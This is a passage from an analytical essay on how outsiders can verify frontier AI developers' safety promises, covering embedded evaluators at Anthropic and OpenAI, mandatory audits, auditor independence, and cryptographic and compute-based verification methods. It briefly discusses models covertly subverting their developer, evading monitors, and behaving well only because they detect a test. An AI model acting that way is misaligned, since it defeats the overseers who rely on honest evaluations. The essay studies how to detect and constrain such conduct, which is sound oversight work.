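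Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners at large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks this comparison counts against the company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argues that they will struggle to keep up with the volume of internal documents while also designing their own tests. The Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks had 15 to 20 people each. Random sampling partly solves the problem of volume. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's check of 100 random messages helped three people judge whether a far larger collection was complete. Six people could verify several specific commitments this way, though they couldn't vouch for the whole company.

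### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models. Each assessor's access depends on its task.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
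|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects |
| Goodfire | The internal computations of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) | One training run |
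| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

- training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developer
- strong tests don't provoke subversion
- models haven't attempted it during internal use
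- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable

Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims, and will list the questions it couldn't answer.

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information or ask for redactions merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may still remove the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can then explain how the gap affects its findings.

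The rule on staff conversations is stricter. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from a mistaken or malicious remark, but it also means that an employee's account of how a safety process really works may never reach the public.

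METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine also objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the research teams. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

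Goodfire's role looks more like consultancy than verification. It will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults, and will publish some of what it learns. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz says Goodfire turned OpenAI down, so it may well be independent-minded, but a government checking OpenAI's commitments couldn't rely much on an assessor whose role is to help OpenAI fix faults.

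Critics say that the agreements break Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

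The critics are right about the promise, because an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and couldn't read their messages would have trouble doing the job. The four defined investigations OpenAI has agreed to may still produce valuable evidence. For example, Apollo could show that a monitor misses a certain kind of deception. But it is less likely to notice a problem outside the investigations' scope, such as the shortened evaluation in the Unicorn story.

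OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible, but worries that the company is replacing a strong pledge with a weak one. The accord calls for so little detail that both could be true.

### Why developers want control over reports

Reuters' sources said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October. Both companies had publicly promised the opposite in September. Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions, and OpenAI says it wasn't seeking approval of reports' full text. One source said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October.

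The companies fear that evaluators will publish trade secrets or take them to a rival, and Anthropic adds that some safety information would help malicious actors. One measure under discussion was to have company employees watch evaluators work. That might prevent copying, but staff would be less candid with evaluators if a colleague were listening. Another was to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would have few drawbacks if it applied only to individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would have forced METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and few groups could replace it.

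Developers can also influence evaluators because they decide whether to invite them back. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research edited their report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also disclosed that they had worried about deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have had less reason to worry about this.

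### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation.

OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to an outside researcher. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal. OpenAI was looking into a leak to the news site The Information, and Balesni says the company's investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research and had worked on the investigation under contract to METR. He denies leaking confidential information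 to the press.

OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and denies that it dismissed them for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

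The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. Wang, by contrast, says the company dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked it to remove her access almost a year earlier. The spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem.

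OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, but Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. They could be afraid even if the dismissals were justified, because they don't know which conduct led to them. Korbak wants clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic's agreement, under which employees are told to share everything except certain categories, comes close. A company could add a list of approved channels and promise written reasons for any dismissal that involves contact with an evaluator.

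### Audits required by law

A company that invites an evaluator in can usually ask it to leave, but Illinois's SB 315 legally requires frontier developers to undergo outside audits. How much a mandatory audit proves depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays it, what it may examine, and what it sends to the state.

California's legislature answered these questions in 2024 in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Each developer would have hired an auditor every year to check its compliance with the law. The developer would have published a redacted version of the auditor's report and given the attorney general the full version on request. The state could therefore have obtained detailed findings without holding the underlying records, but the developer would have chosen and paid its auditor.

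California has since enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern private auditors and certifiers. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the attorney general to designate private organisations that would certify AI models. Certification would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage, and the organisations would have reported to the state every year. Legislators later amended the bill, so its original text shows the idea behind it but not developers' current duties. AB 1405, in the version that the Assembly passed in 2025, required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and gave the public a way to report their misconduct. A register makes it easier to exclude dishonest auditors but does little about the pressure on honest ones who need their clients' next contracts.

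Dean Ball proposed a similar system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license and oversee private bodies that certify developers who choose to take part. In return, developers would be protected from liability when customers misused their models. Ball has called federal pre-release review an involuntary licensing system, and he wrote in Hyperdimensional in June 2026 that he knew of nobody in the Trump administration with frontier AI experience. That is a good reason to use private experts, but officials would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad certifier, particularly if developers could choose between several and preferred the most lenient.

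Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that every frontier developer should engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. The Decoder reports that the evaluator would have no financial ties to the developer, and that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. If the developer pays the evaluator directly, however, the fee is itself a financial tie, which would make the assignment system the more important safeguard. There is experimental evidence that such a system can work.

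### Who pays the auditor

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment on private auditors in Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) covers 473 industrial plants that had to submit an annual pollution audit to the state regulator. Each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor.

For 233 of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

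Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Out of every 100 plants, 93 therefore received a clean report, and at least 52 of those were over the limit. That is at least 56% of the plants with clean reports, compared with 59% of all plants, so a clean report was of little use to a regulator.

The new system cut the share of false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both the old and new rules at the same time were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Plants also responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop concentrated among the worst polluters.

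The old audits caught at most 7 of every 59 violators, or about 12%. In our earlier example, the deterrence condition required a chance of detection above 25%, so audits this weak couldn't deter a breach even if every release were audited.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to measure than a model's danger, because a second team can repeat a chimney reading, while two skilled teams may disagree in good faith about what a model can do. The experiment's lesson applies best to checks with a definite answer, such as whether a test log matches the model on sale.

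AI evaluators may currently depend on developers more for access than for money. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. A developer that can withdraw access has some of the same power over an evaluator as a plant that can hire a different auditor.

An AI law could copy much of the Gujarat system. Developers would pay into a fund, a public regulator would assign auditors from an approved list, and a second team would repeat a random share of the work. With only a few qualified organisations, assignment couldn't be fully random, because the regulator would have to avoid conflicts of interest and match auditors to tasks, but it could still prevent developers from choosing their own auditors.

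### Boeing's delegated certifiers

American aviation law goes further than private auditing and lets manufacturers' own employees do part of the regulator's work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of Boeing's staff to check designs on its behalf, though Boeing still pays them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, faulty sensor data caused a flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A House of Representatives committee investigated the aircraft's approval and found, in its final report of September 2020, that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this but didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 internal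 survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Other causes included Boeing's design of a system that relied on a single sensor and mistakes by FAA officials. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound overall. Congress kept it but required the FAA to approve the representatives individually and banned managers from interfering with their work.

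METR's staff are more independent than Boeing's representatives because Anthropic doesn't employ them, but they are in a weaker position in that no regulator backs them. Under the current voluntary agreements, an evaluator's main way to raise concerns is a public report, which the company may redact first. A law could require auditors to tell a regulator directly and immediately about a serious danger, and protect both the auditor and any employee who helped. It should also ensure that the government has enough experts of its own to understand the warning.

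### When a private checker acts for the state

*Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) is the leading case on when a private body acts for the government and so comes under the Fourth Amendment. It concerned federal rules on drug and alcohol tests for railway workers, one set of which required railways to test staff after serious accidents. The Supreme Court readily treated these required tests as government searches because the railways were compelled to carry them out.

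Another set merely allowed railways to test workers who had broken certain safety rules. The Court rejected the government's argument that these tests were private. The regulations overrode state laws and union agreements that might have prevented testing, and they barred railways from bargaining away the power to test. Workers who refused a test lost the right to do their jobs. The government had also made clear that it wanted the tests and wanted to share in the results. The Court held that these facts showed the government's "encouragement, endorsement, and participation", which was enough for the Fourth Amendment to apply.

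A federal appeals court reached a similar result in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016). The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children is a private non-profit, but Congress has given it special duties and powers to fight child abuse. The court held that the center was acting as part of the government, or at least as its agent, when it opened a suspect's email and attachments.

METR's work at Anthropic is clearly private, because the company invited it in and no official directs it. A law that requires audits is closer to the first set of rules in *Skinner*. If the auditor sends the state only a conclusion about compliance, the developer would probably have to treat the law like any other reporting duty, which courts have generally allowed since *Morton Salt*. Employees and customers would have a better claim if the law made the auditor read their private messages and pass them to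 officials.

The measures that protect auditors from the company tie them more closely to the government. In Gujarat, auditors became more truthful when someone other than the plant they audited assigned, paid and checked them. If an American agency did all three and also received the auditors' files, a court could easily conclude that the auditors were government agents. A legislature that wants independent auditors should therefore assume that the Fourth Amendment will apply to them, and limit what they may search and pass on.

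This needn't defeat the law. In *Skinner*, the Court upheld the tests seven to two, without requiring a warrant or suspicion of a particular worker. It relied on the danger to the public and on rules that left supervisors little discretion. An AI audit law could likewise name the records an auditor may open and limit the auditor's reports to the state to findings and serious warnings. It could also require officials who want the underlying evidence to use a subpoena, which the company could challenge.

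## Ways to check a claim without seeing the secret

An auditor limited to certain records still reads everything in them. The developer would expose less information if the auditor learned only whether it had kept its commitment. In Coe and Vaynman's arms-control model, inspections that revealed only compliance would always make a deal possible. No existing method is that precise, but weapons inspectors have rules that come close, and computer scientists have built tools that come closer for some claims.

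### Managed access at chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member country demand an inspection of a site in another. The site may be an ordinary factory with valuable secrets, so the treaty provides for managed access, in which the inspectors and the inspected country negotiate what the inspectors will see. Under the rules described in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may limit the analysis of a sample to whether it contains a listed chemical or its breakdown products, so the laboratory doesn't learn the recipe for a commercial product. They may also ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of opening them all.

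A country that withholds an item or area from inspectors must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the item or area is unrelated to chemical weapons. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It can limit access to respect its own constitution, but not to conceal a violation. Inspectors should start with the least intrusive methods and may not keep irrelevant material. Refusing access was very ambiguous evidence in Iraq, but under these rules it obliges the country to offer other evidence.

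Govinfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* also requires the American government to first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government needs an administrative warrant for a routine inspection. For an inspection that another country has demanded, it needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause, so a foreign government's suspicion isn't enough. Inspectors may not examine pricing, personnel or research data unless the treaty requires it.

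The president can also refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. A similar exception in an AI law would need tight limits, because otherwise a government that used a developer's models for defence could block checks on that developer.

### An AI inspection on the same lines

If a developer promises to test every model for dangerous biological knowledge before staff start using it, inspectors could check that promise in a secure room at the developer's office, on a computer that has no outside connection and can't copy files. They would take away only their findings. The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality rules, available on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, similarly allow confidential information to be stored on site.

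The developer would show inspectors a list of its models, with code names and technical details hidden. If the list had 40 models and the developer had skipped the tests on four, inspectors who picked ten at random would have about a 70% chance of picking at least one of the four. Picking 20 would raise that to about 95%. For each model they picked, the inspectors would run an agreed query that returned only the date of the first test and the date of the first internal use.

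Researchers have run agreed queries on a real company's data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a study of the video site Dailymotion that used software from the non-profit OpenMined. The researchers wrote their code on mock data, and Dailymotion reviewed it before running it on the real records. Without seeing the underlying data, the researchers found that the site's algorithm didn't disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos. But Dailymotion could have refused any query. A law could let a developer object to a query only if it offered other proof, as the chemical weapons treaty does for inspections.

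Filtered logs need more care than covered equipment, because an inspector can see a cover but can't see that a row has been deleted. The filter should leave a marker for each item it removes, and inspectors should be able to see a few of the removed items, chosen at random. For material too sensitive even for this, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of the audit team read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. METR's experience with unnoticed errors by AI agents suggests that people would need to check some of the summaries against the originals.

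Chemical weapons inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving in a country to enter a site, but within 12 hours the country must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. Because a developer can delete files much faster than a factory can move a tank, an AI law should require the developer's systems to preserve logs, and record any attempt to change them, from the moment inspectors give notice.

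### Why the evaluator needs privacy too

Managed access mainly protects the developer. Bucknall and colleagues argue that external evaluation also has to protect the evaluator, because a developer that sees the test can prepare for it. They compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in some cars used steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure to detect the official test, and weakened the emission controls when the car wasn't being tested. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model.

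Most outside evaluators send their questions through the developer's interface, so the developer can record the questions. Some developers offer not to keep the data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore use a "semi-private" set of questions for commercial models and do not test them on the fully private set.

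One objection to secret tests is that outsiders can't easily criticise them. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a public body could accredit evaluators, and that evaluators could be more open about tests on less dangerous subjects. Another objection is that secrecy makes it harder for developers to help. After an early audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues think deeper access would provide much of the same benefit while keeping the evaluator independent.

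Evaluators have the strongest case for secrecy when a test's questions can be reused. They could more safely explain their general method after the test, so that the developer could point out mistakes.

A neutral intermediary could see both the model and the questions and keep each side's information from the other, but both sides would have to trust that person. A secure enclave uses a computer as the intermediary instead.

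### A private test on a private model

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose operator can't read or change what happens inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to run a secret test on a secret model:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software and the key.
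3. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and produces one overall result.
5. The chip signs the result together with digital fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions, and the enclave publishes this record in a public log.

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the number, but nobody can recover the file from the number. The public can therefore learn that a particular model got a particular score without seeing the model or the questions.

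Schnabl and colleagues tried this in an Amazon enclave on an ordinary processor, using an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that they compressed to fit. They ran three standard tests with 500 prompts each. The compressed model processed 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip without an enclave. At those speeds, a test of a million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave and under an hour and a half on the graphics chip.

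The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as the graphics chip at $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for an ordinary processor without the enclave, which roughly doubles the cost again. Even so, the million-token test would cost only $58. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on graphics chips to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, though they noted in 2025 that such enclaves couldn't yet span several chips, which large models require.

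Compression also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test, from 58.9% to 51.4%. It could similarly lower a model's score on a test for dangerous knowledge, making the model look less capable than it is, so a regulator should insist on testing the full version.

Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute have tried a similar arrangement with OpenMined. Beers and Toner report that the test took less than two hours once everything was in place. Anthropic could not see the institute's biology questions, but it could read the code that put them to the model. The model (GPT-2, from 2019) and the questions were already public, because the aim was to rehearse the procedure. Beers and Toner say that only engineering work remains before the method can handle the largest models. That seems optimistic, since evaluators also need to test agents that use tools for hours, and those tests are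 much harder to run in a sealed environment than a list of questions.

Everyone must trust the company that makes the enclave, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the same test on several manufacturers' enclaves would make a false result harder to produce, but it would also give thieves more places to steal the model from. The developer must also trust that the auditor's hidden code can't leak the weights. Limiting the output to a single score makes leaking them much harder.

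### Proof by mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it, and nobody has to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. It then runs the model and produces a proof that the committed weights gave the stated result.

Most of the work in running a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, explains how to check this without repeating it. Suppose the developer claims that *X* × *W* = *Y*, where *W* contains secret weights. The proof system turns each side into a polynomial in a variable *z*. If the claim is false, the polynomials differ, and two different polynomials of degree *D* can be equal for at most *D* values of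 *z*. If the system picks *z* at random from *p* possible values, then

P(a false claim passes) ≤ *D* / *p*

With *D* = 10<sup>6</sup> and *p* = 10<sup>18</sup>, the chance is at most one in a trillion. Further cryptography ties *W* to the commitment and hides its contents.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of proof for audits. The auditor chooses what to measure, the developer commits to its weights, and the auditor then reveals the questions. The developer can't adjust the model to suit the questions, because the proof would no longer match the commitment. But the developer sees the questions, so the auditor can't safely reuse them on a later model. An enclave protects the auditor better in this respect.

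Producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model. The largest language model with a clearly reported time for a complete proof has 13 billion parameters. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM proved a run of 2,048 tokens on a model of that size in under 15 minutes. Liang and colleagues report 131 seconds for 512 tokens on a model of the same size, and less than half a second to check the proof. They timed only the main operations, so a complete proof would take at least that long. At 131 seconds each, proofs for 500 questions would take about 18 hours.

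That would be practical for an audit, but the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, about 50 times as many. Wang describes a framework that can support a model of that size by proving small pieces of the calculation and merging the proofs. The merged proof stays small and quick to check, but the developer still has to prove every piece. More processors may not help much, because *zkComposer* (2026) found that one leading system stopped getting faster beyond 16 parallel threads, when memory became the bottleneck. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) puts zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers among the methods that need roughly five to ten more years of research.

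Developers can produce proofs much faster if they give up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM took 388 seconds per proof for a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's method takes milliseconds, but the developer has to disclose a sample of the model's weights and internal activity with each proof. Disclosing a few weights once may do little harm, but the disclosures would add up if the developer had to produce proofs for millions of answers.

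A zero-knowledge proof of a test shows that the committed weights produced a certain score on certain questions. It doesn't show that the questions were good, or how the developer trained the model. Proving the training is much harder. Liang and colleagues cite a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

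### What computing records show

Records from chips and data centres can show roughly how large a training run was without revealing the model. If *N* chips run for *t* seconds, each can perform *r* operations a second, and the run uses a share *u* of that capacity, the total is

*C* = *N* × *t* × *r* × *u*

If a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, each able to perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and uses 40% of their capacity, the total is about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. A regulator that knew only the number of chips and hours would have to allow for full use, which gives about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>. To know whether California's law applied, it would need some record of how much of the chips' capacity the developer used.

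The same records can help find a model missing from the developer's list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work and an inspector verifies as much of it as possible. The inspector could use a second data centre, trusted by both sides, to rerun a sample of the jobs. In our example, if the inspector accounted for 95% of the chips' time, the other 5% could supply at most about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations even at full capacity, which is too few for a secret training run above the EU threshold.

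The conclusion holds only if the inspector knows about every chip. Scher and Thiergart propose counting chips in person and installing cameras, or building chips that report their own location. They warn that a developer could split a run between several small data centres, and that an inspector would struggle to tell training from other work by measuring power use if the operator were trying to deceive them. A promising alternative is to limit the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can answer customers' questions but the groups can't efficiently train a large model together. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, most of these methods needed years of further research. They had hostile governments in mind. A regulator that can subpoena a company's invoices and cloud contracts has an easier task, though detailed monitoring would raise constitutional objections in the United States.

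Even perfect computing records measure only the size of a training run, and better algorithms keep weakening the link between size and danger. Ansari points out that training thresholds also miss the computing power used later, when the model answers questions. A capability that normally takes 10<sup>26</sup> training operations might need only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model can reason for longer or make many attempts. Computing records are therefore best for checking whether a list of large training runs is complete, or whether a developer that promised to pause a run has stopped it.

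### What each method takes on trust

| Method | Does it depend on honest hardware? | Does it depend on a complete inventory? | Can it link the tested model to the deployed one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Partly, because the developer's computers hold the records | Yes, of models and logs | If inspectors can compare fingerprints on the servers customers use |
| Secure enclave | Yes | Yes, because it tests only the models it receives | If the product also runs in an enclave |
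| Zero-knowledge proof | No, it depends on mathematics and correct software | Yes, because it covers only the committed models | If the product's answers also come with proofs |
| Computing records | Yes, if chips or meters report on themselves | Yes, of chips | No |

The last column matters most for promises about released products, because even an honest test of a different model doesn't show whether the released one keeps the promise. In the system Schnabl and colleagues designed, customers can also use the model inside an enclave, which won't start if the model's fingerprint doesn't match the audited one. Each answer then comes with a signed link to the audit. Running a popular chatbot this way would be expensive.

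A cheaper solution is for inspectors to visit servers at random and compare the fingerprint of the model there with the one in the audit record. They would also need fingerprints of the filters and hidden instructions, to catch changes that leave the weights untouched. A mismatch would show that the old test result no longer applied, though it wouldn't prove cheating.

Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use, and judged none adequate if the organisation running the model had the resources of a state. Frontier developers don't have a state's powers, but they employ many of the people best able to defeat these tools. The methods work better together, because computing records can reveal a missing model, inspectors can find out why it is missing, and it can be tested in an enclave.

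### Judgement, culture and intent

These methods protect secrets, but they don't make a weak test stronger. An enclave will sign a good result, and a zero-knowledge proof will confirm it, even if the model behaved well only because it detected the test. Seth and Sankarapu's objection to behavioural tests therefore still applies, however securely an evaluator runs the tests.

Some commitments don't specify anything an evaluator could calculate. Seth and Sankarapu give the example of the EU's AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output. The Act doesn't state how accurate the interpretation must be or how to check it. A developer's promise to keep risk "acceptable" has the same problem.

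Cryptography can still help a little with promises like these. Before testing a model, a developer could write down which results it would consider unacceptable and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the document. An auditor could later confirm that the developer hadn't changed its standard after seeing the results. Developers could do this today with few resources, but it can't show that the standard was sensible.

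Safety culture is even harder to verify, because logs don't show whether staff feel free to object. Brundage and colleagues suggest using automated monitoring for fast-changing technical matters and having auditors regularly examine governance and safety culture in depth. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be useful for checking a wide range of claims, including those about how a company develops its models.

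Finding out why managers made a decision may require more intrusion than anything else in this section. Suppose a developer shortens its tests and releases a model a week before a rival does. Records can establish both release dates without exposing any secrets. To learn whether the managers believed the shorter tests were enough, an investigator would have to question them and perhaps read their messages, and might still not find out.
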